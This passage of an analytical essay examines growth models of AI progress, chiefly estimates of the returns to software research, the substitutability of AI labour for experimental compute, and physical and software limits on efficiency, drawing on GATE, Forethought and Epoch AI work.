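The experiments by Patel and Han give this worry empirical support, since data accounted for about two thirds of the gain in logarithmic terms. Some of that gain may not carry over to large models. Small networks have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful data selection than large ones, which can train on mediocre text without much harm. Filtering also shrinks the supply of text that large models need. Text written by AI systems could make up the shortfall, but Patel and Han didn't test it, and its limits are still unclear.

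Better data can also support rapid software progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved considerably in a year when training compute hardly grew, which better data can explain but scale-dependent algorithms can't. If developers can keep improving data without adding chips, the dependence on scale is less of an obstacle.

### Why the models keep a single measure

*GATE* lists most of these problems among its limitations. Its appendix describes a hypothetical innovation that halves the compute needed for a tiny network but cuts it tenfold for an enormous one, a difference that effective compute doesn't capture. The paper also warns that leaving out data could make its automation timelines too optimistic.

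Training also involves delays, because some steps have to happen one after another and data takes time to move between processors. *GATE* cites an estimate that these delays could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so runs that grow fivefold a year would reach 10^28 about two years after it. Beyond such a limit, adding chips would do little for a single training run, but a better algorithm would still help.

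The paper defends the simplification on practical grounds. Researchers understand too little about how efficiency improvements relate to new capabilities to model the two separately, and at a large scale, few quantities predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for software. Separating software efficiency into three kinds would also require estimating three growth rates, when there is barely enough evidence to estimate one.

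That defence works for scenarios in which chips and software improve together, as they have so far. An S that grew partly because training runs grew will still give roughly the right total if the runs keep growing at the same pace. *GATE*'s planner invests in both, so this problem affects its results less than those of a model in which software improves rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. In such a model, the historical growth rate is too high by an unknown amount. On the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, removing the 63% that comes from scale would reduce yearly growth from 2.1-fold to 1.3-fold, although that is a pessimistic reading because it uses the LSTM as the baseline.

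AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how their newest algorithms perform with the previous year's compute, as Davidson asks them to do. In his example, the test would take a third as many operations as the newest training run. A smaller version would show whether the algorithms bring a smaller gain in smaller runs.

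## Estimates of the returns to software research

The return to software research, r, measures the growth of S relative to the growth of the research behind it, so uncertainty about how fast software improves makes r uncertain too. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of their error ranges include 1. For software, whether the true value is above or below 1 matters more than its exact size.

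### Why one is the threshold

Suppose AI systems do all the software research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input grows in proportion to S. Under the research equation, the growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if the parallelization exponent λ is larger than the fishing-out exponent β (r above 1) and slows down if it is smaller (r below 1).

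Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the returns to software research with an example that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The first case corresponds to an r of 0.63 and the second to an r of 1.71.

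Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing further. With the same first doubling time and an r of 3, the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

The threshold is exact only when S measures the efficiency of running AI systems, since that determines how many can run on the available chips. Most estimates of r use training efficiency instead. These estimates apply to the threshold only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective training compute, and there is little evidence on whether it does.

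### Spending data and a chess program

Davidson's r of about 1.25 for software is based on rough figures for research spending. Combined with his estimate that human research labour grows 20% a year, it implies software growth of only 25% a year, while the usual estimate for language models is about 110%. Dividing 110% by 20% would give an r of 5.5, but research at the leading AI companies has also grown much faster than 20% a year.

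The best data come from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into efficiency, counting every 99 Elo points as a doubling of speed. For the research input, they used the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which developers try out proposed changes. They had about 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, enough to estimate the two exponents separately. They estimated β at 0.48, λ at 0.39 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. The estimate of r is only a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the true value could well be above it.

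Dividing the growth rates gives a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which suggests an r of 2.4. But this method is reliable only when both series grow steadily. With the fitted exponents, 23% growth in testing can sustain only 19% growth in efficiency. The rest of the 55% would have to come from earlier years, when improvements were easier to find, and from a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

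Testing seems to matter. A version of the model in which testing has no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004), though it predicts the last fifth of the record almost as well. Causation could also run partly in the other direction, since developers may test more when the work looks promising.

Epoch AI gives its Stockfish estimate more weight than its other estimates and treats it as weak evidence against runaway software progress. However, the estimate is hard to apply to automated research because it measures research input by the number of tests, which depends on available computers as well as the developers' efforts. An r measured this way describes the effect of running more experiments, and adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would not increase the number of experiments proportionally.

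Chess is also an unusually convenient research problem, because developers can measure an improvement by playing games and everyone agrees on what counts as better. An AI developer has to improve many abilities at once and may not discover until a large training run whether a new method works. These difficulties could make returns lower in AI than in chess, but AI also has more possible directions for research, which could make them higher.

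### Four fields with one data point each

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement for four other kinds of software. They measured research input by counting authors of relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They estimated r using Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range was very wide, with a median of 1 and 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5.

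| Software | Doubling time of efficiency | Period | Yearly growth in authors (implied) | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 64% | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 46% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 8% | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 7% | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

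SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best solution to problems with simple constraints, such as scheduling. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs rather than how much computation, so it is especially poorly suited to comparison with the threshold.

All four medians are above 1. Epoch AI says this finding is not statistically significant, although the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The SAT solver result deserves little confidence, however. Another study had concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much to SAT solving as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues converted this into a doubling time by using the two-year figure from Moore's law.

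One average growth rate can't show whether progress is slowing, so these estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Erdil and colleagues chose assumptions under which efficiency and research typically both grow exponentially, where simple division is correct. Their median for computer vision is 1.44, almost identical to the 1.45 from simple division. For Stockfish, using the full record instead of simple division lowered r by two thirds. An equally large correction would lower the vision estimate to about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect one, but nobody can rule it out without a detailed record of progress in vision.

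Forethought also gives a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems. American programming jobs grew 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of about 4. But few programmers do research on algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of research input, and Forethought puts little trust in the result.

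Forethought's best guess from this evidence is 1 to 4. That includes an increase of up to a factor of two for improvements, such as post-training, that multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate across the threshold.

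### Language models and OpenAI's budget

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. They first applied the same Bayesian method, using the number of papers on language processing and deep learning as the research input. The whole 90% range was above 1, and the central estimate was higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning.

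Ho and Whitfill based their second estimate on OpenAI's inputs after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because papers are a weak measure of work at companies that publish little. Spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of 130% a year and the number of staff at 85%. Combining the two required the share of the research budget spent on computing. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. Another calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their stock compensation, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used 67%.

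With the remaining 33% for labour, the calculation is:

input growth = 0.67 × 130% + 0.33 × 85% = 115% a year

r = 110% / 115% = 0.96

The 110% is a log growth rate, equivalent to training efficiency tripling each year. The budget share makes little difference to r, which is 0.99 with a share of 59% and 0.93 with a share of 75%.

This r applies when computing and research staff grow together. If only AI labour can grow, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labour's share of about a third, which lowers the estimate of 0.96 to 0.32. The same correction brings all their estimates below 1, including those based on papers.

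Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a value of about 1 for software in their innovation-network model, as a cautious choice. This is lower than the estimates for computer vision, but higher than the chess estimate and about three times the corrected OpenAI figure. A value of 1 puts software exactly on the threshold, where even slight help from progress elsewhere can make growth accelerate.

### Getting input growth wrong by a third

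Because r is a ratio, any error in estimated input growth changes it. If OpenAI's research input grew a third more slowly than the estimated 115% a year, r would be 1.43 instead of 0.96. If it grew a third faster, r would be 0.72. The table also shows r for different rates of software efficiency growth, from the lower figure for pretraining to Epoch AI's best guess for 2026.

| Research input growth | Software doubles each year | Software triples each year | Software improves tenfold each year |
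|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (a third lower) | 0.90 | 1.43 | 3.0 |
| 115% | 0.60 | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| 153% (a third higher) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.5 |

The estimate of r could easily be off by a third. The calculation uses OpenAI's spending as the computing input, but a dollar also bought more computation each year as chips improved. If OpenAI's cost per unit of computation fell as fast as chip prices, at a continuous rate of about 40% a year, the research input grew by 142% and r was only 0.77.

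Counting research from outside the company, by contrast, would probably lower input growth and raise r. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. OpenAI builds on academic research, and language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. But methods invented outside the big companies may contribute less, because nobody has shown that they work in the largest training runs. Researchers also can't count every paper on computer vision, since most have nothing to do with language models.

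The 110% in the fraction is an estimate for language models in general, but the inputs are OpenAI's alone. OpenAI's pretraining losses improved slowly from 2022 to 2025, which suggests that its pretraining methods advanced more slowly than the field's. Its work on reasoning models, which the losses don't cover, may have made up for this.

### Missing data and a doubtful equation

Better accounting would remove some of these errors, but AI companies rarely disclose how many people work on a method or how much computing its experiments used. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress. They doubt this assumption because reasoning models may have accelerated progress. The sharp break in OpenAI's losses in February 2026 makes steady progress even less plausible.

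Headcount is becoming a worse measure of research effort as AI systems do more of the work. In an Epoch AI study listed in *AI software progress*, contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged "very-high-effort" changes on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. If AI assistance explains much of that increase, headcount growth understates growth in research input, and estimates of r from recent data will be too high.

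In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace compute in research. They found that it can in one version of their model, but not in the other, which takes into account that experiments may have to be close in size to the largest training runs.

The fitted exponents are another reason for caution. For computer vision, the median λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6. That is hard to believe of a field where teams often duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent. This is reasonable if both series grew steadily, but Stockfish shows that r can be far off when they didn't.

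Most models also treat an increase in AI researchers' intelligence as an increase in their number. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. If intelligence is especially valuable in research, the effective r could be higher than the estimates suggest. But if the goal of research is more intelligence rather than more efficiency, progress has arguably been slower and r is lower.

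Knowing r may also not be enough to determine whether progress speeds up. The research equation sets no limit on how much a sudden increase in researchers can achieve in a short time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models should also include a measure of how well researchers can divide and recombine their work. If the amount of work they can usefully do in parallel rises too slowly, progress could settle at a faster but steady rate even with an r above 1.

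### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of existing data would add little and that researchers should run controlled experiments instead. They propose measuring how much software progress comes from better training data and testing whether algorithms that work well in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. They also suggest giving research teams different computing budgets at random and comparing how much they improve the software.

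Patel and Han ran a small version of the first experiment in 2026 and traced about two thirds of the efficiency gain, on a log scale, to data. Ho and Whitfill had said that a large role for data could make a software-only explosion less likely, since better software might then depend on something AI researchers can't easily supply. But AI systems can filter text, check answers and write new training problems, so this result doesn't settle how likely such an explosion is.

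Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 scaling experiments are relevant to the third proposal, but their largest networks were tiny by current standards. A proper test would need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which very few organisations can afford.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that experiments are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Current AI systems probably can't do the whole research process, so trials with them might show diminishing returns even if fully automated research would not. This is a good objection to trials in which AI agents do the research, but a weaker one to the proposed experiments on data, scale and computing budgets, most of which don't require AI researchers.

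Randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams would be the most useful test for r, because the result could replace the 67% share taken from OpenAI's accounts. If λ is 1 and that share is right, a team with twice the computing budget and the same staff should make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Epoch AI lists no such trial among its publications up to September 2026. AI companies are better placed to run one, since they already divide computing power among their research teams.

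## What research consumes: people, AI labour and computing power

To learn whether a new training method works, software researchers have to train models with it, often many times. The computation these tests use is called experimental compute. A company whose AI systems do research also needs chips to run those systems, train each new model and serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues list experiments, training and running AI researchers as three separate places where a shortage of chips could hold back progress. How much a million extra AI researchers would achieve therefore depends on how well more thinking can make up for a lack of chips.

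### Three ways to count research

Because *GATE* measures research in dollars, $10 billion has the same effect whether a company spends it on salaries, experiments or AI researchers. The paper argues that this measure becomes more suitable as research relies less on people. Its drawback is that it doesn't rise when chips get cheaper, even though the same budget then pays for more experiments.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines human labour, AI and capital (machines and equipment). Neither people nor AI systems can do the work of the equipment, so a fixed amount of equipment limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. For chip research, Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would make progress about a hundred times faster. In software research, physical compute for experiments takes the place of capital.

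The innovation-network model of Davidson and colleagues counts only human and AI labour. In this model, more chips help software research by running more AI workers, but not by allowing more experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has the same restriction and warns that its results don't cover shortages of training or experimental compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes experimental compute, but holds it constant while AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency.

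### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

Economists often combine two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the combined research input and replaces I in the research equation. K is experimental compute and L is human and AI labour, both set to 1 at the start. The weight γ (gamma) is compute's share of the research budget at the start, if the company spends efficiently. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

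Suppose labour rises a hundredfold, compute stays at 1 and γ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so labour contributes 100^(−1), or 0.01. The average of 1 and 0.01 is 0.505, and raising that to the power −1 gives 1.98. With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5 and labour contributes 10. The average of 1 and 10 is 5.5, and squaring that gives about 30.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
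|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

If compute also rose a hundredfold, research input would rise a hundredfold in all three cases. The parallelization penalty applies after this step.

The result also depends on γ, which sets the weights on labour and compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a two-thirds weight for OpenAI. With that weight and a fixed amount of compute, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies research input by only 1.5, 4.6 or 16 when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 1 or 2 respectively.

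### When software can run ahead of hardware

Whitfill and Wu worked out when software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI systems can do all the research. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for additional compute, and the usual condition applies: r must exceed 1. If σ is 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on compute. When that weight is two thirds, r must exceed 3, and few published estimates are that high.

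If σ is below 1, research input approaches a ceiling while each further improvement gets harder to find, so progress slows. Progress could accelerate only if β were negative, but then it would also accelerate with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

With σ below 1 and plentiful AI labour, research input can grow only as fast as experimental compute in the long run. Suppose a company's chip budget is constant, chips improve at a continuous rate of 40% a year and r is 1. Software efficiency then also settles at 40% growth a year. AI researchers could produce a burst of progress at the start, but software efficiency couldn't keep growing faster than hardware efficiency.

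### Software progress that hardware bought

Even when people did all the research, cheaper chips let them run more and larger experiments, so part of the progress that growth models credit to software research came from hardware. OpenAI's growth rates after the release of ChatGPT, 130% a year for spending on compute and 85% for staff, give a rough idea of how much. If compute also became cheaper at 40% a year, a two-thirds weight on compute and a σ of 1 give this breakdown:

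| Source of growth | Contribution to research input | Share of the 110% yearly growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Larger compute budgets | 87 points | 67 points |
| More staff | 28 points | 22 points |
| Cheaper computation | 27 points | 21 points |
| Total | 142 points | 110 points |

On these figures, cheaper computation contributed about as much to software progress as hiring did. Hardware research therefore raises effective compute both by increasing the stock of computing power and by speeding up the growth of S. Each extra percentage point of growth in chip efficiency adds about half a point to software growth.

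If staff is the only input in this calculation, r is 110/85, or 1.3, and AI researchers could sustain accelerating progress on their own. With compute included, r is 0.77, of which labour contributes only about 0.26. If OpenAI had kept its compute constant while its staff grew 85% a year, software growth would eventually have fallen from 110% to about 22% a year.

These numbers rest on the assumptions that σ is 1 and that all of the growth in compute caused progress, though some of it may have gone to poor experiments or idle chips. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. *GATE* has the same problem, because the benefit of cheaper experiments is included in θ, the constant that sets how much progress a dollar of research brings, so if chips stopped improving, *GATE* would probably predict too much software progress.

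### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ directly from 27 observations of four AI companies, each covering one company in one year. They inferred it from how much a company increases its compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to pay. Halving the relative price of compute makes a company use six times as much of it per researcher if σ is 2.58, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

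In the baseline version, research combines labour with raw compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is estimated at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, AI labour could largely replace extra chips. The other version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are tests close in size to the company's largest training runs, and estimates σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

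The two versions give opposite results because they use different prices for the same purchases. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when the cheaper input is a good substitute. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that labour was a poor substitute for it.

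The near-zero estimate is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

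They don't discuss a further consequence, which is that training compute now appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out. This leaves only the relation between relative prices and headcount among companies with similar training compute. A weak relation there is very little evidence about whether research needs large experiments. The same problem undermines one of their arguments against the baseline version. They argue that adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but with data built this way, it was almost certain to.

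The baseline has problems of its own. AI companies bought more compute for reasons other than its price, including the discovery that larger models work better. The regression can mistake this enthusiasm for a response to falling prices, which would make σ look too high. The estimate also varies with the sample and the data:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
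|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main result. That is too generous for the raw-compute column, since 0.89 is below 1, unlike the main estimate, and the true value for 2020 onwards could easily be below 1 too, given a standard error of 0.67. The difference matters little at first. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies research input by 7 when σ is 0.89 and by 10 when it is 1. But when σ is 0.89, research input cannot exceed about 325 times its starting level, however much labour grows.

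The study still provides the only direct estimate for AI companies, but it doesn't settle whether chips will limit AI research. The 2.58 figure suggests they won't, but it relies on a crude guess about how companies used them.

### How AI companies divide their chips

More recent evidence suggests that experiments and other preparatory work take most of the computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared total spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the cost of the final training runs that produced released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

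OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for nine repetitions of all that year's final runs, or for 900 experiments that each cost a hundredth as much as those runs combined. These figures overstate the number of experiments, because some of the money went to generating data and because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

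These figures fit poorly with the assumption that research compute is a third of training compute, although the categories differ and the reported "training" budget presumably included much more than final runs. Using the wrong fraction would bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the true fraction changed over time, but not if it was constant, since the error would then change every observation equally. Denain and Wu have only one period for each company, so we can't tell from their data whether the fraction changed.

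Epoch AI also compares compute with the cost of staff and of serving customers. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections, and those for the other two companies come from their stock market filings.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
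| Inference for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | at most 30% | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

If we count only R&D compute and staff, compute's share is at least 59% at Anthropic, 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. Staff costs include people who don't do research, which makes the share too low as an estimate of γ. R&D compute includes final training runs, which makes it too high. A γ of about two thirds therefore looks reasonable for three very different companies.

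The table also implies that Anthropic would have had about 1.7 times as much R&D compute in 2025 if it had stopped serving customers and used those chips for research. But it would have lost its revenue, and it could have made this move only once.

AI companies are buying more chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its total expenses in 2025. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. We would expect this if AI labour can't replace chips, but growing customer demand could explain it just as well.

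### Do experiments have to be large?

The strongest reason to think that chips are indispensable is that the benefits of some methods appear only in large training runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. One example is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between network size and data, since small tests would hardly have shown its advantage.

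If experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, better software doesn't let companies run more of them. An algorithm that doubles the value of each operation improves the experiments and the training run equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. Companies could then run more experiments only by buying more chips or by keeping their largest runs small.

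Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. The Transformer's history partly supports this, because small experiments identified it as the better design, though they understated its advantage at scale. But AI systems doing research would relieve the shortage of computing power only if they could shrink experiments further than people already do.

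Better researchers can also choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a staff as good as a company's best researchers would make progress six times as fast as an equally large staff of median researchers. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but most economic estimates of σ ignore the quality of labour.

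When software efficiency, S, doubles, a company can use its existing chips to run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs in the production function then grow in proportion to S, and so does F, whatever the value of σ. The condition for accelerating progress is again that r is above 1. This is a strong reply because it removes the fixed input on which the objection depends.

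It requires experiments to benefit from better software as much as AI labour does. Suppose better software lets the same chips run four times as many AI researchers but only twice as many useful experiments. With σ below 1, experiments limit progress, and r has to exceed 2. If useful experiments must stay near the size of the largest run, better software adds no experiments, and no value of r is high enough. The dispute therefore depends on how the size of a useful experiment changes as models improve, which nobody has measured well.

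Some evidence suggests that companies are getting more work from their chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work. Some of the gain may come from faster memory in newer chips. Running agents is only part of research, but it is directly relevant to reinforcement learning, where the model being trained spends much of its time attempting tasks.

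Forethought also points to the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection. It is less convincing against a milder one, because progress may depend on how many large experiments a single leading company can run, and those companies' research budgets grew enormously over the same period.

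Estimates of σ are also available from elsewhere in the economy. A study of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. At that value, with equal weights on the two inputs, even unlimited labour could raise output only fivefold. Forethought doubts that the figure applies to AI research, because the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two in the underlying data, whereas in AI research it could change by many orders of magnitude. Longer-run estimates also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit whatever input is plentiful. AI researchers might make that adjustment within weeks.

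Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. If ρ is −0.2, unlimited labour could speed up software progress about 32-fold. With a thousandfold rise in labour, research input rises 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if it is 0. Forethought understates this difference by concluding that the choice of ρ within this range matters little in the early stages, when AI has raised research labour 10- to 1,000-fold.

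The weights make an even larger difference. Forethought gives labour and compute equal weight and calls the choice less important, but company accounts suggest a weight of about two thirds for compute. With that weight and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to less than 8. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, so it would have to argue that ρ is closer to zero or that compute should have a smaller weight than companies' spending suggests. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone will raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude within a year.

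## Upper limits on efficiency and a ten-year worked example

By default, *GATE* lets software efficiency rise at most 10,000-fold above its 2025 level and hardware efficiency at most 100,000-fold. The hardware limit has some support from physics, while the software limit is largely a guess. Forethought considers it possible for software to improve 100,000-fold in a year, which would exceed *GATE*'s limit. Over ten years of constant research spending, though, the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows software progress more than the limit does.

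### How much computation a dollar could ever buy

*GATE* caps hardware efficiency at 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, compared with 10^18 today. The cap is based on the price of electricity, which would limit efficiency even if chips were free.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many operations per joule could be possible with CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all current processors. These chips use most of their energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Transistors working at this minimum would constantly make errors, and reliable ones probably need 10 to 100 times as much energy. A 4-bit multiplication takes at least 30 transistor switches, and perhaps 3,000 in a chip with realistic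 control circuits.

If only transistors used energy, the central estimate would be 1.9 × 10^16 operations per joule. Including the energy used by the wires lowers it to 4.7 × 10^15. For 16-bit numbers, this is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. Ho and colleagues put one standard deviation at a factor of five in either direction.

To turn this into a price, *GATE* assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A dollar then buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for roughly 10^24 operations with 4-bit numbers. Spread over a chip's ten-year life, that is 10^23 operations a year.

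The calculation mixes two precisions, since the limit assumes 4-bit numbers and the starting value of 10^18 uses the H100's 16-bit speed. Using 16 bits for both leaves less room for improvement. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If the chip were free and 207 times as energy-efficient, the same work would cost $14.50 instead of $33,000, a 2,300-fold saving. If electricity also cost a tenth as much, the saving would be 23,000-fold, or 4.4 orders of magnitude instead of 5. Energy efficiency accounts for only 2.3 of those 4.4 orders, and the rest depends on almost free chips and very cheap power. *GATE* lets users choose any maximum between 10^21 and 10^25.

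A different kind of hardware could get past the CMOS limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that energy efficiency could improve by two orders of magnitude with present technology and by about six near Landauer's limit. The higher figure assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits and uses no extra energy for reliability. The reliability margin that Ho and colleagues consider necessary would reduce that gain by one or two orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which would recover energy instead of releasing it as heat, might improve efficiency further but would require a radical redesign of chips.

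### Guesses about the limit for software

Software has no comparable physical limit. *GATE* notes that many standard algorithms already run as fast as theory allows, but nobody has established such a bound for training an AI system. *GATE* instead offers three rough arguments for where the limit lies, which give very different answers.

One argument about the upper limit on software efficiency relies on a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. They proved, roughly, that a network needs at least n × d parameters to fit n data points with d dimensions smoothly. *GATE* applies this to ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with n at 1,000 and d at 40, which gives 40,000 parameters. If the network learns from 400,000 small patches of images, training takes about 10^11 FLOP. Training ViT-Huge/14, a leading image-recognition network, took 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so software efficiency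 would have room to improve by ten orders of magnitude.

However, 1,000 is the number of categories in ImageNet, and the theorem requires the number of images, which is about 1.3 million. Using that number for both the parameters and the training data raises the minimum to about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which reduces the room for improvement from ten orders of magnitude to 4.4.

Another argument compares AI with the human brain, which Ajeya Cotra estimated performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Davidson's median estimate for training AGI with 2020 algorithms is twelve orders of magnitude higher. But *GATE* counts from 2025, when software efficiency had already improved by roughly two of those orders. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn.

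The last argument is an extrapolation from the past trend. Software efficiency for language and vision improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or four orders of magnitude in a decade, and *GATE* describes another four as more likely than not. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past gain to the Transformer, so another four might require a discovery of similar importance.

*GATE* allows a range from 50 to 10^8 for the maximum. Its table of defaults gives 10^4, but the accompanying text gives 10^5.

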